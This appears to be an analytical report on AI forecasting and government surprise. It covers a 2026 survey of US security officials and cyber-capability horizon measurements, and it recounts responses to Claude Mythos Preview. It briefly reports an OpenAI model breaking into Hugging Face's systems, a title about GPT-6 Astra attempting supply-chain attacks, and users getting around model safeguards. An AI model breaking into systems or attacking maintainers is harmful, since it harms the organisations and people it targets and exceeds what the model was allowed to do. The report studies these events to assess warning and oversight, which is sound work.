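On Ikani's scale, the January edition rates as moderate for analysis, since its contributors described existing abilities well but gave little guidance on the pace of progress. The process also rates as moderate, because the report reached many governments but its first update came late. There is too little evidence to grade the political dimension, which depends on what decision makers believed when they received the report and whether they took it seriously.

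### What American officials expected in 2026

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) is a rare record of such beliefs. It reports a survey of 111 national security specialists, carried out for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Serving or former US government employees made up 87% of the group, with a median of ten years' service. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and White House staff. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who co-wrote the survey, said that her institute had found this group very difficult to reach in the past (quoted in Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

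Respondents answered more than 70 questions. The survey defined AGI as human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and respondents gave the years by which they thought it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AGI emerge? | Median 2032; 80% of respondents expected it by 2035 |
| When will AI go far beyond human level? | Median 2038; twenty respondents said never |
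| Will reliable warning signs come before AGI? | 39% confident, 39% sceptical, 5% very confident |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; middle half of answers from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents said at least 10% |

These officials expected much faster progress than the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, whose date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047. However, the definitions differ, and the researchers answered almost three years earlier. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that the officials' dates are close to those of professional forecasters. Early-warning efforts may have influenced the officials, or both groups may have reacted to the same news. Several respondents wrote that they had moved their forecasts earlier in recent months.

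Some descriptions of the results overstate them. Mauro reports that Tkeshelashvili said at the launch event that respondents were very confident AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median respondent gave this a one-in-three chance, and opinions varied widely. The survey report also states that respondents were clear that no mechanism exists for acting on a warning sign of lost control, but this finding comes from the written comments of a small group. It is consistent with better-supported results, since 59% of respondents named speed of response as one of the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats.

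### Whether the survey could serve as a baseline

The survey could help measure surprise at future events because it records what officials expected beforehand. Suppose the earliest of an official's three dates for AGI was 2028, meaning the official saw a 10% chance of AGI by the end of that year. If AGI arrived by then, the official's surprise would be 3.3 bits.

However, the survey came too late to be a baseline for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced that model shortly before the survey opened, so the answers probably reflect whatever officials had learned from it. The survey is a better baseline for the July disclosure that an OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because it closed just before that disclosure. But none of the published questions was about the probability of such a break-in.

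The respondents were also unusually interested in AI. The organisers invited 350 people through professional networks and respondents' suggestions, and 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. A typical minister or general probably knew less about AI. The 87% figure combines serving officials with former ones, who can no longer act on a warning. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey and has published a call to prohibit superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe. Its involvement may have affected who agreed to answer.

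A second survey would be most useful if the organisers questioned the same people again. Even if the samples were random, which they aren't, a result near 39% from two separate groups of 111 would have to change by about 13 percentage points before we could be reasonably sure that opinion had moved. The organisers could also add questions whose answers will be known within a year, and ask which forecasts and official assessments each respondent had read. Evaluators could then compare readers of the International AI Safety Report with similar officials who had not read it.

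## Claude Mythos Preview: what capability trackers expected and what they measured

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company judged the model too good at breaking into software for a general release, so it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing to let them fix flaws in their own code first. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed American officials only after the announcement, but several groups that track AI hacking ability had made estimates before it. Those estimates show what a well-briefed official could have expected.

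### How AISI measures a cyber time horizon

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a suite of self-contained security tasks, each with an estimate of how long a human expert would need. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI timed experts completing over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. AISI runs a model on every task and works out the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time.

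The method comes from METR. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, used it for an earlier study of hacking and gives the formula:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's ability, β is the task's difficulty, measured as the logarithm of the expert's time, and *a* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get harder. A model succeeds half the time when β equals θ, and 80% of the time when β is lower than θ by 1.39/*a*. A model's 80% horizon is therefore always shorter than its 50% horizon, so we should only compare horizons at the same success level.

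AISI also limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, which lets it compare new models with old ones, but the results understate what the models can do. In its more realistic simulations, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects models would perform better still with more.

Finally, AISI fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every D months, then after t months:

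horizon = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that D was 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months based on growth since late 2024. Leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which both appeared in April, substantially exceeded both trends.

### A worked example

Under AISI's limits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Anthropic released it at the end of September 2025, about 6.2 months before announcing Mythos Preview. At the slower rate, the horizon should have grown to 16 × 2^(6.2/8) ≈ 27 minutes by then, and at the faster rate to 16 × 2^(6.2/4.7) ≈ 40 minutes. Mythos Preview instead succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that AISI rated at eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth after AISI removed the token limit.

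The table shows when each trend would have reached eight hours.

| Horizon in September 2025 | Doubling time | Expected in April 2026 | Trend reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 8 months | 27 minutes | January 2029 |
| 16 minutes | 4.7 months | 40 minutes | August 2027 |
| 32 minutes | 8 months | 55 minutes | May 2028 |
| 32 minutes | 4.7 months | 80 minutes | April 2027 |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes Sonnet 4.5 as below the frontier in hacking, so the best models probably had longer horizons. The last two rows therefore start from a hypothetical model with twice Sonnet 4.5's horizon. Even with that higher start and the faster rate, the projection reaches an eight-hour horizon a year after Mythos Preview.

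Completing the six long tasks does not prove that the model's horizon was eight hours. A model that could solve only 61% of tasks of that length would still have a 5% chance of solving all six. AISI had few human timings for these tasks, so some may be easier than rated. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, which is too short to show where the model would start to fail. AISI could therefore tell that Mythos Preview was far above the trend, but could not measure how far above it was.

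### The February estimate

AISI made the 4.7-month estimate internally and published it on 13 May, five weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Until then, its public figure was eight months, from its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The report called this "an estimated upper bound" on the doubling time, which means that progress may be faster. But the executive summary left out this qualification and described the length of tasks as doubling "roughly every eight months", so a minister who read only the summary would have taken eight months as AISI's best guess.

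The February figure is weaker evidence of what AISI expected because AISI published it late. Outsiders have only AISI's word for its date, and they can't tell whether AISI would have published it if Mythos Preview had matched the eight-month trend. An organisation with several internal estimates could publish whichever one looked best after the event. The figure isn't very flattering, though, since AISI reports that two models beat it by a wide margin. It is fair evidence of what AISI's analysts believed in February, but not of what ministers believed, unless a dated briefing shows that they received it.

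Two British ministers published a similar figure before AISI did. In their letter *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told business leaders on 15 April that capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight previously. They did not say whether this was the February estimate or a newer one. A newer one seems more likely, because the February estimate of 4.7 months would normally round to five and the ministers linked the faster pace to recent tests that included Mythos Preview. The letter therefore doesn't show that ministers knew of the faster trend before the announcement.

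Similar estimates were publicly available. In July 2025, Peters, a software engineer who funded his own study, estimated a five-month doubling time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a larger study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, which used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The article was online by the day of Anthropic's announcement.

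| Estimate | Public from | Doubling time | Horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | July 2025 | 5 months | 6 minutes in mid-2025 |
| AISI, November 2025 | December 2025 | 8 months at most | Over an hour in mid-2025 |
| Lyptus Research | By 7 April 2026 | 5.7 months since 2024 | About 3 hours in February 2026 |
| AISI, February 2026 | 13 May 2026 | 4.7 months | Not given |

The growth rates are fairly close, but the horizons for mid-2025 differ about tenfold. *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025) based the times for its hardest tasks on the fastest teams in hacking competitions, who are quicker than ordinary professionals, and estimated many others with help from an AI model. Each model had only one attempt at each task. The paper argues that such figures are valuable because policymakers can understand them easily. But policymakers would have had very different impressions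 of models from the same period depending on whether they heard "six minutes" or "over an hour".

AISI's delay probably did outsiders little harm, since two independent studies had already estimated the doubling time at five to six months. But an official would still have had to decide whether to trust those estimates, which came from a hobby project and a small firm, over the government's published figure.

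### Was it a real jump?

AISI's first results were mixed. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported "continued improvement" on short, self-contained challenges and "significant improvement" on multi-step simulated attacks. The model succeeded on 73% of expert-level challenges; no model could complete any of these before April 2025. It was also the first to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test does not show that it could break into a well-defended company.

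Sceptics soon pointed to GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 finished the same simulation in two of ten attempts and outperformed Mythos Preview on some of the short challenges. AISI concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

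However, AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. A newer version finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, while AISI by then credited GPT-5.5 with three. Two equally capable models would differ by that much about a quarter of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence that the newer version is more capable. The newer version also finished, in three of ten attempts, a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no other model had finished.

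Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index of hacking ability and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview given to Project Glasswing's participants was 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but both are entirely above zero, so both models were probably ahead of the trend.

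Epoch AI built this index after the event. Several older benchmarks were close to their maximum scores, and much of the gap between the two models appears only on newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The index is good evidence of how large the jump was, but nobody could have used it to predict the jump before April.

Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI found a clear advance in this skill, but much less evidence of an advance in finding flaws. After the announcement, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 major organisations rose to 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use through Project Glasswing, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

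The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, provided the best-known sceptical evidence. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in their code and reported four others that turned out not to be flaws. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, and its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on it. Even a perfect tool would find little if few flaws remained, so the result is better evidence of how good the earlier tools were than of how good Mythos Preview is.

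AISLE, a security start-up, claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. But recognising a flaw that someone else has already found may be much easier than finding it. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as equal to elite security researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in this area is mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious, which saves people time.

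The sceptics therefore have a good case about the model's ability to find flaws, but a weak one about its ability to exploit them. Much of the alarming news was about the thousands of serious flaws that Anthropic said the model had found. This complicates measuring surprise, because an official shocked by that number may have been reacting partly to Anthropic's spending, which no capability tracker was trying to forecast.

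The Lyptus study also suggests that an earlier model could already complete some long tasks. When the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens instead of two million, its 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Someone who knew this would have been more surprised that a model could complete an eight-hour task every time on a small budget than that it could complete one at all.

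### What tracking gave decision makers

Trackers got the direction right and became more worried before the announcement. In the first two rows of the worked example, AISI's February revision moved the expected date of an eight-hour horizon forward by about 16 months. Mythos Preview completed tasks of that length about 17 months before the revised date. An official who knew the February estimate would have expected a date roughly halfway between the old estimate and the actual one, although these figures depend on the weak starting point.

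The public also had some notice. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, online by 1 April, described rapid progress by AI agents on realistic attack scenarios and introduced advice for defenders. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the American think tank IAPS, describes Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, as a notable jump. Opus 4.6 had found over 500 flaws in open-source software. An official who noticed that release had a reason to expect further advances.

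Trackers' failure to predict the size of the jump mattered more for some decisions than for others. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control access and keep thorough logs. Those precautions made sense on either trend. But a company that runs a power grid or a factory has to plan updates around shutdowns. IAPS cites a survey in which only 15% of organisations with industrial equipment installed updates at least monthly. Such a company would plan very differently for a threat expected in August 2027 than for one that already existed.

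Published scenarios did little better on timing. *AI 2027* came close to describing such a model. Early in 2027, its fictional company has a model almost as good as the best human hackers. The company shows it to the government and keeps it from the public, though mainly to speed up its own research. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about nine months before that point in the story. Hacking ability therefore advanced faster than the scenario predicted, even though the scenario had generally been too fast. Hacking scores had also beaten most forecasts in AI Digest's 2025 survey.

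Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was more cautious. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, published in January 2024, NCSC expected the threat up to 2025 to come from "evolution and enhancement" of existing methods. In its later outlook to 2027, NCSC judged it "highly likely" that AI tools would give more states and criminals the ability to break into systems. On the British government's scale, that phrase means a probability of about 80% to 90%, so if the prediction came true, the surprise would be at most 0.3 bits. But the prediction would come true whether AI improved steadily or in one large step, so a good score would not show that NCSC had foreseen a model like Mythos Preview.

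### Tests that ran out

METR had a similar problem with its broader software tasks. It tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, and METR considered its measurements in this range too unstable to extrapolate from. When AISI removed the token limit, models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a horizon at all.

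When a model has nearly mastered a test suite, its results can show that it is ahead of trend but not whether the trend has changed. In May, AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break from the trend or the start of faster growth. By July, it described them as among the largest jumps it had seen since testing began. That month it estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the closed ones in hacking, but did not give a new doubling time.

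Newer tests did not stay difficult for long either. ExploitBench still separated the best models in June, but Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on it in September. On CyScenarioBench, which tests complete operations, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29% of runs. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded in 59%.

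AISI built harder simulations with NCSC's advice. The hardest, "Zero Energy", has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones", and its designers did not deliberately leave a route open. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models, with their safeguards against hacking switched off, solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never solved it. NCSC responded with a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

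A move from no successes to complete success looks like another jump, but AISI can't estimate how many months early GPT-6 Astra was from a pass-or-fail result on one simulation. It would need partial scores for older models on the same simulation to establish a trend, as it has for "The Last Ones".

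## Claude Mythos Preview: who was told, when, and how governments responded

Anthropic told some American officials about Mythos Preview before announcing it publicly. On 7 April 2026, the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting about it. This response was much faster than in 2023, when the White House took seven weeks after GPT-4's release to bring in the heads of AI companies. Whether officials were also less surprised depends on what they knew beforehand, and much of the evidence on that comes from anonymous sources.

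| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| By 29 March | Anthropic warns senior US officials about Mythos | Unnamed sources for the date; Anthropic confirmed the briefings later |
| Early April, or later that month | Vice President Vance and Bessent question technology chiefs by phone | Unnamed sources |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Public |
| 7 April | Bessent and Powell warn bank chiefs | Unnamed sources, then a White House adviser on the record |
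| 10 April | Canadian officials and banks meet | Finance ministry spokesperson |
| By 14 April | AISI publishes its evaluation | Public |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order on voluntary testing | Public |
| 11 June | Senator Warner relays the NSA chief's account | Warner on the record, at second hand |
| 12 June | US government bars foreigners from two Anthropic models | Public; the reasons come mostly from unnamed sources |
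| 23 June | CNN reports a warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance | Public statement |
| 30 June | US government lifts the ban | Public |

### Before the announcement

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 29 March that Anthropic was privately warning top officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. An Anthropic spokesperson later confirmed that the company had told senior officials before any outside release what the model could do in attack and defence, according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the same publicly, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026).

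The start date of the briefings is less clear. Fortune (2026) wrote on 10 April that Anthropic had warned officials at least a month earlier. It credited Axios, but the Axios article of 29 March gives no start date. Officials therefore had at least nine days' notice of the announcement, and about four weeks if Fortune is right.

Anyone who followed the technology press also had nine days' warning. By 29 March, Fortune had obtained an unpublished Anthropic post describing Mythos as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". A more general sign came months earlier. In *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, Goldstein quotes Yoshua Bengio's observation from the end of 2025 that advanced AI systems were, for the first time, finding large numbers of unknown software flaws.

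Reports disagree about the date of Vance's call with technology chiefs. *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (Varghese, 2026) relays a CNBC report that the call took place a week before the release. Anthropic would not discuss the call but told reporters that it had met top officials the previous Friday, apparently 3 April. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* places the call in the same week as news that unauthorised users had got into Mythos, which would put it after the announcement. There may have been two calls, or one of the reports may have the date wrong. The date matters because a call before 7 April would be some of the best evidence that senior officials acted on a warning rather than reacting to the announcement.

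*How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) describes Vance as alarmed on the call. He worried about attacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants that local governments could not handle. In February 2025 he had told a summit in Paris that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. People familiar with the matter said a White House briefing contributed to his concern, so he may have been surprised at the briefing rather than on the call.

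### One meeting, two explanations

Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs came to the Treasury at short notice. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television and said there was "definitely a sense of urgency". He also said the bankers were already in town that day for other meetings, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

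All of this fits officials who were shocked and officials who were ready equally well. They called people in at short notice, and Powell's presence suggests that they feared for the financial system as a whole. But they had known about the model for at least nine days, and may have waited for the announcement so that they could speak freely, on a day when the bankers were a short drive away. *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, calls the meeting "undoubtedly a reflection" of Anthropic's earlier talks with the government, but this is an inference from press reports and Anthropic's own statements.

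The meeting is evidence for one of these explanations over the other only if that explanation makes such a meeting more likely. Suppose shocked officials would call one nine times out of ten, and prepared officials eight times out of ten. Someone who had considered the two explanations equally likely would then put the probability that officials were shocked at only 53%.

Both explanations could also be true at different times. Officials may have been badly surprised when Anthropic told them in March, but fairly composed by 7 April. A study covering only the day of the announcement would then miss the surprise.

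Better evidence may exist in government files.

| Evidence | Would suggest shock | Would suggest readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations and papers for the meeting | Staff wrote them on 6 or 7 April | Staff had drafts in March |
| Notes of Anthropic's briefings | Officials disputed the claims or asked basic questions | Officials compared the model with earlier forecasts |
| Budgets | No money for defence against AI hacking until after April | Money set aside in 2025 |
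| Guidance to banks | Nothing about AI that finds software flaws | Earlier notices that the meeting could build on |

Meeting papers may be the hardest to get. Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* states that the meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement. Calendars and emails about it may still survive. The paper proposes that regulators give participants a written summary of future meetings like it. The summaries are meant to protect banks from later lawsuits, but they would also be the kind of dated document that evaluators need.

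The public evidence on the other points is mixed. Regulators already required banks to hold some capital against cyberattacks, and on 23 March Treasury had announced a series of events on AI in finance, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said that work on a framework for testing AI used in government had begun before the release of Mythos. FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) quotes a security executive as saying that the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump ordered in June "mirrors" a proposal in the AI Action Plan of July 2025.

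But the government still had not set up that clearinghouse by the time of Mythos Preview, more than eight months after the plan. Treasury did not have the model it was warning banks about, and was still seeking access ten days after the meeting, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Senior officials most likely knew the model was coming but had prepared little for it.

### Who learned from the news

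Accounts of the advance briefings mention American officials and some people in industry, but no foreign regulator. Canada's finance ministry, central bank and large lenders met three days after the announcement. The governor of the Bank of England named Mythos as a risk in a speech on 15 April, and the bank's resilience group was arranging an emergency briefing for chief executives, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House*. The head of Germany's information security agency told the press to expect "upheavals" in how people deal with software flaws. EU officials negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered them access in early June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). They lost it within days because of the American ban.

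Britain was better placed than the United States because AISI had early access to the model. AISI had published its evaluation by 14 April (Willison, 2026, *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*), so when British ministers wrote to business leaders the next day, they could cite their own institute's tests. Bessent and Powell had spoken to the banks eight days before that letter and may have had little information beyond Anthropic's description of the model.

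Some parts of the US government also knew more than others. Anthropic briefed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect infrastructure such as banks and power plants. Two weeks after the announcement, CISA still could not use the model, although the National Security Agency (NSA) could, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Smaller companies had the least notice. JPMorgan Chase, whose chief executive missed the Treasury meeting, was already a partner in Project Glasswing, but Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) found that few firms with access specialise in securing infrastructure. These specialist firms may also have had less time to prepare than Anthropic suggested. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported a forecast by the head of Anthropic's testing team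 that other companies would release similar models in six to 18 months, but GPT-5.5 appeared the same month and came close to Mythos Preview in AISI's tests.

The spread of surprise was probably significant on the scale from Ikani and colleagues. A small group at the top of the US government and several dozen organisations knew early, while most other decision makers seem to have found out from the announcement. This rating deserves low confidence, because people who heard late were not necessarily surprised. A central banker who already expected such a model in 2026 could have read about it in a newspaper and felt little surprise. The uneven access is more useful as a possible natural experiment than as evidence for this rating.

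### The sceptics' view

Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks Mythos is "a big deal" but unlikely to be the end of the world. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, he compares AISI's weakly defended test networks to the world's worst goalkeeper, against whom any striker would look good. He adds that organisations rarely lose money by predicting calamity. Peter Swire, a former White House adviser quoted in the same article, says a large fraction of cybersecurity professors consider the model "pretty much what was expected".

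If Swire is right, Mythos Preview resembles DeepSeek-R1, which is said to have shocked officials more than it shocked specialists. But these professors spoke after the event, and such a model had been at least a year away on AISI's trend, so hindsight bias may partly explain their calm.

Martin's point about incentives applies to officials as well as companies. Nobody would blame a regulator for calling an unnecessary meeting in April 2026, but one who did nothing before a serious attack might lose their job. Even officials who thought Anthropic was exaggerating had a reason to look alarmed. Some of Anthropic's own statements were more restrained. Clark called the model ahead of the curve but not a "special model", according to Fortune (2026).

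### June: a senator's account, a ban and a joint warning

On 11 June, Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a hearing that General Joshua Rudd had told him Mythos broke into almost all of their classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours". Rudd heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

This claim is thinly documented. Warner probably spoke at that day's Senate Banking Committee hearing, titled "AI and the American Dream" (Huamani, 2026, *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence*). But the committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026) covers Senator Elizabeth Warren's questions and does not include the remark. An article in the *Economist* made the remark famous, but its author later wrote that it would be a mistake to take the remark literally. According to Straight Arrow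 News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, the NSA had reportedly used Mythos to test its own networks and has not published the results.

Even if the quotation is accurate, we could learn little from it about what the NSA had expected. Warner did not say when Rudd told him, or whether the result was worse than the agency's specialists had predicted. Rudd had led the NSA only since March and came from special operations, according to The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* (2026), so his reaction might differ from the specialists'. Warner was also arguing for compulsory testing of new models, which gave him a reason to choose the most alarming example.

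The next day, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and from Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards that had been on public sale for three days. According to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. The department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the ban on 30 June.

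Officials gave several reasons for the ban. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Amazon's chief executive had told Bessent that users could get around the models' safeguards. The White House had already threatened controls after learning that an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had gained access to Mythos. Unnamed officials also complained that Anthropic had not taken their concerns seriously, but the company said the government had approved Fable 5's release. CEPA, a think tank, argued that officials had overstated the added risk and that the ban did nothing about the real weaknesses in commercial software.

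On 23 June, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months* (Regan, 2026) reported a joint warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, that models able to launch attacks that could overwhelm governments and businesses were months, not years, away. This came 11 weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview, too late to count as a warning of it. It is more useful as a stated expectation about later models, although "months" sets no clear deadline and the reported warning includes no probability. Evaluators would also have to decide what counts as such an attack. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, a serious breach but much less severe than an attack that overwhelms a government.

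### Why response time is a weak proxy

President Biden signed his executive order on AI 230 days after GPT-4's release. President Trump signed one 56 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, about a quarter of the time. The shorter gap alone doesn't show that three years of capability tracking made the government faster or less surprised.

Speed is a poor measure of readiness, because the US government responded fastest in June, when its policy was most erratic. The June ban came three days after Fable 5 went on sale, faster than any other formal measure in the episode. But Axios' sources described it as a blunt instrument that officials had deployed hastily, and Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* treats it as a sign that Washington had no plan. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June, before its general release, reportedly at the administration's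 request.

How quickly a government responds depends partly on the legal powers it already has. A Treasury Secretary needs no new law to invite bankers to a meeting, and the Commerce Department could use an existing export control power overnight. Compulsory testing takes much longer to introduce, and Warner and four other senators argued in August that a rigorous process would ultimately need an act of Congress. A government might therefore start with the measures it already has the power to take, even if officials think another would work better.

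Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the executive order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, and technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). This political delay had nothing to do with how surprised anyone was in April. The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Yet by mid-April the White House budget office was telling departments that it was preparing to let them use Mythos (Fortune, 2026).

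The final order is hard to interpret because accounts of how it changed differ. Chatham House reports that lobbying cut the period for testing models before release from 90 days to 30, which suggests that concern had weakened. Bessent told senators that the only change from an earlier draft was a shorter deadline for setting up the clearinghouse, also from 90 days to 30, which suggests greater urgency. Warner, who had seen a draft, called the result "watered-down".

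CISA would normally help power and water companies respond to a model like Mythos, but it had lost more than a third of its staff, and Trump had proposed cutting its budget by up to $707 million. A slow response from CISA could therefore be due to a lack of staff, even if the agency had foreseen the problem. The cuts suggest that the White House did not expect a sudden rise in the threat, but it may have had other reasons for wanting a smaller agency.

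Governments can also act quickly just for show. Jake Braun, a former deputy cyber director at the White House, told Axios that "engagement for engagement's sake is usually a huge waste of time". He thinks meetings help only if officials behind the scenes turn them into policy and check how it would work in practice. Bloomberg later reported that the government had asked several large banks to search their systems with Mythos, so the Treasury meeting probably had some effect.

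### What Trump said in the autumn

On 14 September, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 4 October, the Washington Examiner reported that he had announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November, Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

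These statements could show Trump gradually accepting that he had been wrong, which would be a delayed sign of surprise. But he had signed an order on dangerous models in June, three months before the "hoax" remark, so his policy did not follow his public statements. He may also have held all these views throughout, since someone can dismiss the idea that AI will destroy humanity and still want protection against hackers.

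Even if Trump did change his mind, the cause would be hard to identify. GPT-6 Astra arrived in September, AI companies were lobbying him, and his party faced midterm elections in November. A private briefing may have mattered more than any of these. We would learn more from even a rough estimate dated before September than from all four statements.

### Models that stay inside the company

Evaluators have usually timed a government's response from a model's release date, but that date is becoming less useful. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally before it announced the model, and said it had never formally planned a general release. In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. A government could learn of such a model months before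 the public does, or it might never learn of it.

An evaluator therefore needs three dates for each capability: when the company first had evidence of it, when someone told a decision maker, and when the public found out. For Mythos Preview, outside testing had begun by March, officials knew by 29 March, and the public announcement came on 7 April. The time between the first two dates is how long the company took to pass on the news. Officials' lead over the public is the time between the last two, which in this case could have been as little as nine days.

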